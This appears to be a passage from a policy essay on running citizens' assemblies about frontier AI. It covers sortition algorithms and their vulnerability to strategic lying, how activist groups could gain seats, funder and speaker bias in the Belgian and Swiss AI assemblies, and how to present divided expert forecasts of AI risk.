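| Volunteers | 177 (2.5% of letters) | 1,170 (7.2% of letters) |
| Members | 40 | 60 |

The Swiss organisers sent everyone a short questionnaire about AI and asked at the end who would be willing to attend for four days. They could therefore compare the volunteers with the people who answered the questions but did not volunteer.

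| Share of each Swiss group | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Political left (0–3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Canton of Vaud, where the assembly met | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The final draw more than reversed the surplus of graduates. That was probably right, since graduates may also have been more likely to return the questionnaire. The draw did less to correct the political imbalance. The right regained about a third of the share it had lost, and the left ended up slightly further above its share of respondents. These numbers are tiny, though, since 8.1% is three of the 37 people who answered the question.

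The Swiss draw had targets for age, sex, education and political position, but none for opinions about AI. The organisers had the data to set one, because all 734 respondents had been asked how they felt about AI's effect on society: 37% were positive, 30% neutral and 31% negative.

In Belgium the organisers began correcting earlier, when they posted the letters. They sent half to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who seldom volunteer, and a third to people aged 16 to 24, whom they wanted to over-represent. Even so, 28 of the 60 members (47%) had some higher education, against a target of 41%, and only two had no more than primary schooling, against the four that the target implied.

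People missing from the address list have no chance of being chosen. The Swiss addresses came from the Federal Statistical Office, and the Belgian ones from a commercial database covering three million residents. In Germany the municipalities hold the registers, so organisers must first choose a sample of towns, a problem that *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tries to solve.

### The second draw as a mathematical problem

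Suppose *n* people volunteer for *k* seats. For each trait, the organisers set a quota, which is a minimum and maximum number of members with that trait, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. A valid panel is any set of *k* volunteers that meets every quota. A selection algorithm gives each valid panel a probability, and a volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include them. These chances add up to *k*, so the average is *k*/*n*.

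Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. In Switzerland 15 of the 87 graduate volunteers became members (17%), compared with 25 of the other 90 (28%). Some inequality is necessary to get a representative group, but older methods produced far more than they had to. They picked members one at a time, looking only for someone who seemed unlikely to break a quota later, and did not control each volunteer's overall chance of selection.

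Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, proposed an algorithm called LEXIMIN that makes the lowest individual chance as high as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. There are far too many valid panels to list, so it works in steps:

1. Start with a few valid panels and find the probabilities that make the worst-off volunteer's chance as high as possible.
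2. Search for another valid panel that would improve the result, add it and recalculate.
3. Stop when no further panel would help, and draw one panel at random using the final probabilities.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on the volunteer pools of ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older algorithm gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%, and LEXIMIN raised that minimum to 2.6%.

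The draw can also be public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel's number. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them. This protects well against the suspicion that a sponsor picked its friends, and an assembly on AI should copy it.

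LEXIMIN can reward lying. Suppose that exactly half the panel must be graduates and half must be over 45, and that the pool has many young graduates but no older non-graduates. Every young graduate on the panel needs an older non-graduate to balance them, so no young graduate can serve. If one of them claims to be an older non-graduate, the others can serve, but only on panels that include the liar. LEXIMIN then puts the liar on every panel to maximize the others' chances.

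*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) introduces an alternative called Goldilocks, which tries to keep any volunteer's chance of selection from being very high or very low. It minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. In seven of nine real pools, both its highest and its lowest chance came within 10% of the best that any algorithm could achieve. In four of the nine, however, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer had to be on every valid panel.

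*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes another option, which is to make every valid panel equally likely. Drawing 40 names at random, and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas, would do this but take far too long. The paper's algorithm reaches the same result faster and produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools. The method resists lying well under certain assumptions, and it makes the outcome hard to predict, so a briber doesn't know whom to approach. However, some volunteers have a very low chance of being selected. For a contested subject like frontier AI, where people have a motive to cheat, either method looks safer than LEXIMIN.

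### How a small movement could gain seats

Random invitations are the main defence against organised groups, because a movement can't invite its own members. The most its members can do is accept more often than other people when invited.

Suppose a movement that wants to halt AI development has 2% of the population. In a perfectly representative assembly of 40, it expects 0.8 seats. If a share *p* of the population belongs to the movement and its members volunteer at *r* times the usual rate, their share of the volunteers is

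*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *r* = 5, that comes to 0.10/1.08, or about 9%. A plain lottery among the volunteers would then give the movement about 3.7 seats on average, and roughly a one-in-six chance of six or more. Three or four members would rarely change the outcome of a vote, but if the assembly splits into five tables of eight, most tables could have a committed, well-prepared advocate.

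A more disciplined movement could win many more seats. Only 2.5% of the people invited in Switzerland volunteered. If every invited member of the movement accepted and everyone else volunteered at that rate, members would make up 45% of the volunteers and could expect 18 of the 40 seats. The same calculation applies to a group that wants no limits on AI.

Quotas on age, sex and education would not help much, since the movement presumably has members of every age and both sexes. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether such quotas also balance opinions. They drew 250 panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's level of concern about climate change with the pool's. With no quotas, an average of 9.4% of seats, or nearly four, were in the wrong category. With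 seven demographic quotas the figure was 9.5%, and adding party affiliation reduced it only to 9.1%. A direct quota on climate concern cut it to 3.5%.

These errors came from chance alone, because the comparison was with the pool itself. A real pool of volunteers may also lean to one side, which would make the errors larger. Party may be an even poorer guide to opinions about AI, because the American parties have been slower to take clear positions on it.

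### What a quota on opinion does, and what it costs

Organisers could ask all volunteers what AI companies should do, and reserve seats in proportion to the population's answers. In the CBS News/YouGov poll, 12% chose stopping and 37% chose the current pace. If everyone in the movement is among the 12%, and everyone outside it volunteers at the same rate whatever their opinion, the expected numbers in an assembly of 40 are:

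| Situation | Seats for the movement | Seats for all who want a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Movement volunteers at the usual rate | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Five times the usual rate, no opinion quota | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Five times the usual rate, opinion quota, honest answers | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Five times the usual rate, opinion quota, members claim to favour the current pace | 3.1 | 7.9 |

If the movement's members answer honestly, the quota restores the balance of opinion exactly. It only partly corrects the movement's share of seats, because its members still crowd out other people who want a halt. If the members lie, the quota backfires, because they take seats meant for people content with the current pace while unaffiliated supporters of a halt fill the seats reserved for that view.

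Volunteers can greatly improve their chance of selection by lying about their opinions, which organisers cannot check as they could an age. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real pool. A panel of ten on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, but only four of the 100 volunteers belong to that group. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has an 8% chance. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance. In anecdotes that Baharav and Flanigan collected from organisers, people who lie usually claim to belong to an under-represented group, and mostly act alone. However, a movement could coordinate such lying by emailing its supporters.

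An opinion quota also depends on the survey question used to define it. A quota based on the CBS poll would reserve about five of 40 seats for people who want AI companies to stop, while one based on the Quinnipiac poll, which used softer wording, would reserve 12. Whoever picks the question therefore has power over the membership, and should have to justify the choice to someone outside the organising team. Some people will also refuse to answer, as with the 16 of 177 Swiss volunteers who did not place themselves on the left–right scale. Each added quota also leaves fewer valid panels, which makes people's chances of selection less equal.

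An opinion quota is still worth having for AI safety. Without one, a skew of opinion in the pool carries over to the assembly, even if everyone answers honestly. When Kalayci and colleagues asked people in Britain which of two possible members would represent them better on climate change, differences in party or climate concern mattered more than differences in any demographic trait. An assembly that matched the population on age but had hardly any members who were relaxed about AI would struggle to convince the public.

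Organisers can make lying harder by asking about AI in the first questionnaire, among other questions, before anyone knows which answers will count. The Swiss questionnaire would have suited this. They should group the answers into broad categories, perhaps three, so that no group of volunteers is tiny. They can also exclude people with a professional stake. Belgium barred holders of political office, party employees and serving diplomats, and an assembly on frontier AI could bar employees of AI companies and paid campaigners on either side. It shouldn't bar ordinary supporters of a cause, because they are part of the population too.

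### Pay, childcare and other ways to raise acceptance

The most dependable way to limit infiltration is to get more ordinary people to accept the invitation, because nobody can defeat that by lying. In the example, the movement's members volunteer at 12.5%, five times the Swiss rate of 2.5%. If everyone else volunteered at the Belgian rate of 7.2% and the movement's rate didn't change, its expected seats would fall from 3.7 to 1.4. People who come mainly for the fee help reduce the movement's share, since activists would probably have come without it.

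The Belgian panel's acceptance rate was nearly three times the Swiss assembly's, even though the panel required three weekends and the assembly two. The Belgian rate was also above the 2% to 5% that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues give as typical. Belgians could register online, by email, by phone or by post, and a call centre answered their questions. The Swiss had to complete an online questionnaire, and the organisers thought the short deadline and the technical subject had put people off.

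Each Belgian member received €320, payable at the end of the process. Parents of children under 12 got professional childcare, and members who lived more than 100 km from Brussels got a hotel room and dinner. People who needed assistance could bring a companion, and everyone could speak their own language. All 60 members attended the first day, and three dropped out later. Snohomish County paid more, but eight of its 40 selected residents missed the first day.

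The comparison suggests that a larger fee doesn't replace practical help, though two cases can't show which measure made the difference, and the countries differ in many other ways. A fee does little for a parent whose babysitter cancels on Saturday morning. The Belgian fees came to about €19,000 in total, so an organiser with a national budget has little reason not to offer both a fee and childcare.

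Organisers could measure the effect of pay by offering €300 in a random half of the invitation letters and €600 in the other half, then comparing how many people accept and who they are. They could then pay every member €600.

### Replacing people who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if people drop out before the first session. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. These are largely the groups organisers work hardest to recruit.

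Many organisers keep alternates in reserve, often by drawing a second panel with the same quotas. This wastes reserve places on substitutes for people who almost always turn up. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their algorithm simulates several hundred sets of dropouts and picks the reserve that best restores the quotas on average.

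If the estimates of each person's chance of dropping out were correct, a reserve half the size of the panel would work as well as being able to call on every remaining volunteer. The results were less clear for actual dropouts from three American assemblies. In two of them, the best method was a version of the algorithm that treated everyone as equally likely to leave, which suggests that the estimates were poor. More consistent records would improve them.

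The method also assumes that people drop out independently, but a rail strike can keep away everyone from one region. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) adjust the initial panel slightly so that it should stay balanced even if the dropout estimates are wrong and people leave together. They found that preparing for too hostile a pattern of dropouts tended to produce worse panels than preparing too little. An organiser with decent records should therefore plan for moderate errors rather than the worst case.

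### Detecting a skewed group

Comparing the members with the population reveals little when there are only 40 of them. In the infiltration example without an opinion quota, seven or eight members would want a halt, compared with about five in a representative assembly. A fair lottery would produce eight or more by chance about one time in ten.

The pool of volunteers gives a much clearer signal. Among 177 volunteers, 33 would want a halt instead of the expected 21, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred draws. So organisers should compare the whole pool with a good population survey that used the same question before they draw the panel. A gap doesn't prove that anyone organised it, since worried people may be keener to come. Either way, the remedy is to send more letters or add a quota.

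For the panel itself, organisers can calculate the share of seats in the wrong opinion category, as Kalayci and colleagues did, and compare it with the same figure for a thousand simulated fair draws. They should also check traits that had no quota. The Swiss members, for example, voted regularly and mostly had enough money, so people who have given up on politics may have been missing from an otherwise diverse group. It is best to use answers members gave before the draw, because people may answer differently once they know they have a seat.

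If organisers discover a skew only after the final vote, they can still test how much it mattered. For example, if the panel had three too many supporters of a halt, organisers can subtract three votes from the side those members favoured and see which recommendations still pass. This recount can't remove the effect of what the three said in the discussions.

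## Who runs the process and who supplies the evidence

After the lottery, organisers decide who will speak to the members, what they will read and who will answer their questions. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody et al., 2020), a study of citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms, cites earlier research suggesting that this information influences participants' opinions more than anything else in the process.

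An organiser can capture a process without acting in bad faith. People who work on AI mostly know other people who work on AI, and when they need a clear speaker they ring someone they trust. As a result, the members may hear mainly from people who have built careers on the technology. The Belgian and Swiss assemblies on AI both ran this risk, and in both the members ended up more favourable to AI than when they started.

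### Belgium, 2024

The Belgian foreign ministry commissioned the panel while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, and three private firms ran the panel. The presidency wanted European industry to become more competitive by adopting technologies such as AI, so the ministry had a view on AI before the panel met.

According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, the organisers avoided opening with a lecture on AI and its challenges because that would have set a framework for everything that followed. Instead, the members chose the themes, and speakers responded to their questions. But on the first afternoon the members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields including health, defence and job placement, and talked to the presenters. Demonstrations also set a framework, because the audience sees a product working in a prepared presentation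 and seldom meets the people it has failed, such as a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejected.

The organisers also excluded any description of how AI works, saying that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". They wanted to avoid details that would soon be obsolete, which was reasonable for a panel on work and education. On AI safety the same choice would be a serious mistake. Much of the case for worrying about frontier AI rests on how developers make it. They train a model on data instead of writing its rules, so they can't read those rules to find out what it will do in a new situation. A member who has never heard this has little reason to be cautious about a system that behaves well in a demonstration. The Belgian members seem to have noticed the gap, because they wrote in their final text that it is essential to understand where an AI system's data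 come from and how developers train it.

The acknowledgements list 35 guest speakers and experts whom the organisers consulted. Two worked for Microsoft, and many of the others came from universities, hospitals, public agencies and technology firms. None was listed as affiliated with a trade union, consumer body or campaign group. Some of the academics may have been sharp critics of AI, but nobody there had the job of making the critics' case.

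Another Microsoft employee sat on the oversight committee, the outside group that is supposed to check that the process is fair. One of its seven members worked partly for the foreign ministry that had commissioned the panel. The committee met four times. It also had to promote the panel as its "ambassador", which makes it hard for members to say publicly that the panel has gone wrong.

As an experiment, a technology company also used Microsoft software to transcribe and summarise some of the discussions. The organisers compared the summaries with facilitators' notes and found details missing in a few cases. But they wrote in the panel's report that the software "always produces consistent, high-quality results".

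The members answered the same questionnaire at the start and the end, scoring each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI could offer the country new economic opportunities | 4.9 | 4.9 |

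These are big changes for three weekends. Almost all the members already agreed that AI was useful, so the panel did not teach them that. Their trust in politics, the federal government and the European institutions moved by 0.2 points at most, so they probably had not just become more positive about everything. However, the organisers reported no control group and warned that the figures apply only to this panel.

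### Switzerland, 2025

The EPFL AI Center convened and hosted the Swiss assembly, and funded it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. It left the design and facilitation to Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies. Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, gave the main introduction to AI, which covered its history, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. Two members of the national parliament discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty.

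The Swiss members, unlike the Belgian ones, learned how AI works, but from someone whose institution has interests in the subject. EPFL does AI research and needs money for it. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* mentions that EPFL researchers belong to the team behind Apertus, a Swiss language model. Among their 20 proposals, the members asked policymakers for lasting funding for AI research and development, naming EPFL, ETH Zurich, other universities and the Apertus project as examples.

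This may not mean much, since anyone in French-speaking Switzerland asked to name a place that does AI research would probably name EPFL. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies, so the members may have arrived wanting to fund the universities. Still, a speaker who thought the money would do more good in schools or at a regulator would have given them an alternative to compare with the proposal.

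The 39 members who completed the exit survey rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, slightly above the 9.4 they gave to Demoscan and the University of Geneva. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than at the start. The EPFL AI Center calls this change statistically significant, but its final report does not give the size of the change or mention a control group.

The neutrality scores are less reassuring than they look, because members can notice a rude facilitator or an interrupted question but not the absence of a speaker nobody invited. Control of AI may have been one topic that lacked speakers. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 40% made preventing uncontrolled AI one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. The members' preamble calls for limits on AI's ability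 to make decisions by itself. One of their 20 proposals would create a body to audit companies' and users' ethical compliance, but none would set such a limit. The members had to narrow eight groups of issues to five and may have cared more about jobs and copyright, or they may have heard too little about control to turn a worry into a policy.

### Learning or framing

Learning could reasonably explain both changes of mind, in which case the assemblies worked as intended. People often fear a technology they know only from headlines, and the members spent days with specialists who could correct their mistakes. The Belgians also heard a presentation on the EU's AI Act, and finding out that a law will cover a technology is a good reason to trust that technology more.

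On the other reading, the members' views shifted towards those of the people presenting to them. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 makes this harder to dismiss, because the audience there shifted in the opposite direction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if AI companies were left largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about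 the subject, the average rose by 12 points and nobody's estimate fell. Of ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

The attendees chose to hear a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker co-wrote the study, so the percentages can't be generalized to the public. The results also don't strictly contradict the European ones, since a person can trust today's tools more and fear future systems more. But newcomers at Harvard became both more alarmed and more confident after about an hour with a prominent critic of AI. It's hard to believe that worry would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.8 if the Belgian ministry had hired Soares for the first afternoon.

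To tell learning from framing, organisers have to vary the evidence, because both are effects of the event and a control group could not separate them. They could divide 60 members at random, show demonstrations to one half and documented failures to the other on Saturday, and swap the programmes on Sunday. If the halves disagree on Saturday evening but agree by Sunday evening, the order of the evidence made no lasting difference. If the gap remains, some of what looks like learning is an effect of what people saw first. If individual changes in score have a standard deviation of about 1 point, a gap of more than about half a point between two halves of 30 would be unlikely to be chance. Trust in Belgium rose by 1.2, so a panel of that size could detect a large framing effect but would miss a small one.

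This test would detect only the effect of order. Measuring how much the choice of speakers matters would require two organisers with opposite sympathies to run separate assemblies with members drawn from the same lottery. That would be expensive, but a government planning a major decision on frontier AI could afford it.

Organisers with less money can compare what members write with what they answer in private. In their final text, the Belgian members warned of lost pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, and they suggested a robot tax. Yet their average agreement that AI threatens employment had fallen to 1.5, close to complete disagreement. One follow-up question would have shown why. Members may have expected new jobs to replace the old ones, or most of them may not have absorbed what a few colleagues wrote in the chapter on work.

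### Experts who stay apart

Specialists disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so an organiser can't just ask an expert with no stake to explain the consensus. Many of the people who know most about the newest systems also work for the companies that build them.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between them, and the other half from their uncertainty about their own answers. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. An organiser therefore can't assume that company witnesses will play down the danger, because a chief executive who predicts that AI will soon surpass everyone is both giving a warning and advertising the product.

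Long discussion does not always bring experts closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity that brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups' views did not move materially closer over four months of discussion, even with incentives for sharing good arguments.

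The institute then ran a smaller, more intense version. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant 31. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing attention from policymakers and the public, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

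Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups had different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned started from what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives.

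Even this careful exercise had a selection problem. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for it, and the foundation's staff helped pick the concerned experts. Those experts' 20% is therefore not a fair estimate of what specialists in general believe.

By 2025, some of the 2022 forecasts could be checked. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. This favours the specialists on the speed of progress. But across all 38 questions with known answers, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk. An organiser therefore can't use the forecasting record to choose which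 side writes the briefing.

The experts' views are much closer on some other questions. The last row of the table below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That survey ran in May and June 2026 and had different participants than the 2023 debate.

| Median forecast | Concerned group (2023) or AI experts (2026) | Sceptics (2023) or superforecasters (2026) |
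|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The general public put the chance of that last event at 35%, so members probably don't know that both groups of forecasters think a serious AI disaster is more likely than not. A briefing that covered only the disagreement over extinction would leave that out.

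### What balance can mean

Organisers should give members both estimates of the risk rather than a single combined figure. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for numbers of such different sizes, is about 1.5%. The choice of formula changes the result more than sixfold, and hardly anyone in either group would recognise it as their own view. Each estimate should come with that side's main reason and a sentence on how the organisers found the people behind it.

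Witnesses should be balanced on the question the members have to answer. If the options range from no new limits to a twelve-month halt, each option needs a capable advocate. Giving equal time to an optimist and a pessimist is not enough, because someone's estimate of the risk doesn't determine what they want done. One of the 2023 sceptics thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. A separate session can cover the size of the risk.

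A fair objection to giving each advocate the same 15 minutes is that a fringe position gets the same platform as a mainstream one. Organisers can meet most of this objection by keeping the equal time and telling members roughly how many specialists hold each view, where a decent survey exists. This is better than leaving the fringe position out, because members can take into account that a good speaker belongs to a small minority but can't weigh an argument they never heard.

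Organisers could also use figures from the 2026 survey when they ask members for conditional judgments. The institute asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Members could say what rules they would want in each case.

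Employees of AI companies still have to take part, because they know things about unreleased models and past incidents that nobody else does. They should testify about those facts, and an independent specialist should be there to ask about what they leave out. They shouldn't give the general introduction or be the only members of the oversight committee.

### Separating the funder from the organiser

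The evidence for keeping the funder away from the programme comes from individual cases and is mixed. In late 2024 an Irish platform for patient organisations, science and industry convened a citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare. An official of the national health service, which would use the technology, sat on the jury's "independent" oversight panel. The jury nevertheless called for a statutory regulator to license AI in healthcare and impose penalties, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*.

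Separating the funder from the choice of speakers is still worth doing, because it costs little and removes a suspicion that no result can dispel. The funder should pay the whole budget before anyone chooses speakers, under a contract that gives it no say in the choice. Hiring a specialist firm, as Belgium and Switzerland did, helps only in part. The firm depends on governments and institutions for future work, so it may avoid speakers who would annoy the client, even if nobody asks it to.

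This is why the oversight committee matters, and why the Belgian one was too weak. A committee for an assembly on frontier AI should have a chair with no stake in the subject. If it includes someone from an AI company, it should also include someone who campaigns for strict limits. It needs the power to add or replace speakers. Its members should be free to publish their disagreements, and somebody else should promote the assembly.

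### One briefing that opponents sign

Organisers can ask opposing sides to produce a single briefing together:

1. Each side writes its case in two or three pages.
2. Each side then summarises the other's case, and rewrites the summary until the other side accepts it.
3. An editor sorts the factual claims into those that everyone accepts, those in dispute and those that nobody can yet answer.
4. Everyone signs. If someone still objects to a passage, the objection goes in the margin, so that no side can block the briefing by refusing.

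The 2023 debate suggests that the second step is feasible even between people whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold, but it also shows that organisers shouldn't expect the two sides to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had done research with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Several thought they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is more useful for a briefing than a compromise.

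Hearing both sides also seems to help lay people judge facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two that argued against each other. Among people with little confidence in their initial view, 76.7% ended up with the right answer after a debate, compared with 56.4% after a single adviser. Among those who started out very confident, the advantage was about 7 points. Unlike forecasts of catastrophe, these claims had known answers, so the experiment supports using opposing witnesses on factual matters more than on the size of the risk.

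Two signatures on a briefing may be too few, because an AI company and a campaign for a halt could both sign one that assumes AI will soon be extremely powerful. Someone who doubts this should also have to sign, as should someone who thinks that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. In the Scottish juries, where speakers appeared in pairs for and against wind farms, witnesses complained that the format was too simple for a subject with more than two sides.

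### Finding witnesses and declaring interests

Good witnesses are hard to get. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues report that the Scottish organisers approached 25 people to find seven, one of whom came from the project's own board because nobody else was available. The organisers of another project, on electricity, approached 34 people for seven places. At those rates, organisers who need 12 speakers should expect to ask between 40 and 60 people. Those who start late will take whoever can come, which favours AI companies because they have staff to spare for a Saturday, while a critic from a small charity may not be free.

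The Scottish project didn't pay its witnesses, and neither did the nine other projects that Roberts and colleagues compared it with. Five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment inappropriate or unnecessary, but one witness complained that industry could afford slick presentations that voluntary groups couldn't match. Paying a modest fee to speakers whose employers aren't paying for their time, and letting speakers appear by video, would narrow that gap.

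The interviews with these witnesses are also the best argument for declarations of interest. All of them worried about bias in the others' evidence, but several did not seem to recognise that they might be biased too. Jurors found the introductory speaker helpful but questioned his supposed neutrality, and he was the only speaker without an opponent. One person in a similar position delivered much of the Swiss assembly's introduction.

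A witness on AI safety should declare their employer, any shares or options in AI companies, the main funders of their work and any public position they have taken on the question. Funders are included because critics of AI have financial backers too. A declaration tells members what to ask about, but it doesn't remove bias, and it may lead members to discount a sound argument because of who pays the speaker.

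Members should also be able to call witnesses themselves, but not at the very beginning. People who are new to a subject don't know whom they need to hear, and may ask for speakers who share their existing opinions. In a set of citizens' juries on nuclear power, the organisers chose the first speakers and the jurors picked later ones from a list of people who had contributed to a public inquiry. An assembly on AI could reserve the last third of its speaking time for witnesses its members choose, and let every side nominate people for the list. If members ask for somebody the organisers left out, the oversight committee should find out why.

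### Publishing the evidence

*Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon et al., 2022) examined the public reports of 23 British citizens' assemblies, panels and juries on climate change. All the reports gave some details of who the citizens were, but none gave a detailed account of how organisers had chosen the experts or the people who oversaw them. An assembly on AI has even more need to explain its choices, because it can't draw on scientific institutions as well established as those in climate policy.

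The Belgian organisers deserve credit for printing the names and employers of nearly everyone involved. Outsiders can criticise Microsoft's part in the panel only because they did so. A future assembly should also publish the briefing, the slides and recordings of the talks, and its reasons for rejecting any speaker nominated by a side. The briefing and the list of speakers should come out at least two weeks before the first session, so that critics have time to get omissions corrected.

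### Chatbots at home

Organisers can control what happens in the sessions, but most members will be able to consult an AI system outside them. In the Swiss survey, 70% of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. A member who asks one at home whether AI is dangerous gets an answer from a company's product. The answer may be fair, but nobody can check it, because no opponent has signed it off and no other member will see it.

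The Swiss members wrote that they had deliberated "without using AI". Banning AI during sessions is sensible, but organisers can't enforce a ban in people's homes. A complete ban would also be hardest on members who rely on AI to translate or simplify difficult texts. A more realistic rule would let members use chatbots privately, but ask them to tell the group when a claim came from one and to have it checked before anyone relies on it.

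On the second day of the Scottish juries, after the witnesses had gone, two organisers served as information officers and checked the handbook or the presentations when jurors asked or a misunderstanding took hold. An assembly on AI would need people in this role at every session, and they should answer to the oversight committee. The experiment with AI advisers suggests that members who consult a chatbot anyway should, as a simple precaution, ask it for the best case on each side.

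## Running discussions so that reasons count

After hearing balanced evidence, members have to make sense of it together, usually at tables of about eight people. Researchers have closely studied three ways these discussions can go wrong. The group can polarize, its members can conform to one another, or its more advantaged members can dominate.

### How a table goes wrong

Like-minded people polarize partly because they want approval. Someone who finds that everyone at the table worries about AI may take a slightly stronger position to look sincere.

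The rest comes from the arguments people hear. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a halt to AI development and ten against it. Eight supporters of a halt each arrive knowing three arguments for it and one against, picked at random. If they voice only the arguments for a halt, each will leave knowing about nine for and still one against. If they voice everything they know, each will leave with about nine for and six against, a more balanced set than they brought. So a like-minded group need not polarize if somebody gets its members to share the arguments they know for the other side.

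Conformity means that members move towards the same view, whatever it is, without being given a good reason. People generally avoid disagreement, and newcomers to a subject may suspect that a confident majority knows something they don't. Both motives are strong on frontier AI, because most members are newcomers. Conformity narrows the range of opinion, but a good argument can too, so agreement alone doesn't show which was responsible.

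Some members dominate a discussion because they speak more, speak more fluently or are listened to more. Men and people with more education or money often have these advantages, and the group's opinion may drift towards theirs. In a discussion about AI, members might also defer to someone who works in software, even on how much risk is acceptable, where programmers have no special authority.

### What the tests found

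*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers that split roughly evenly on whether discussion increases or decreases polarization.

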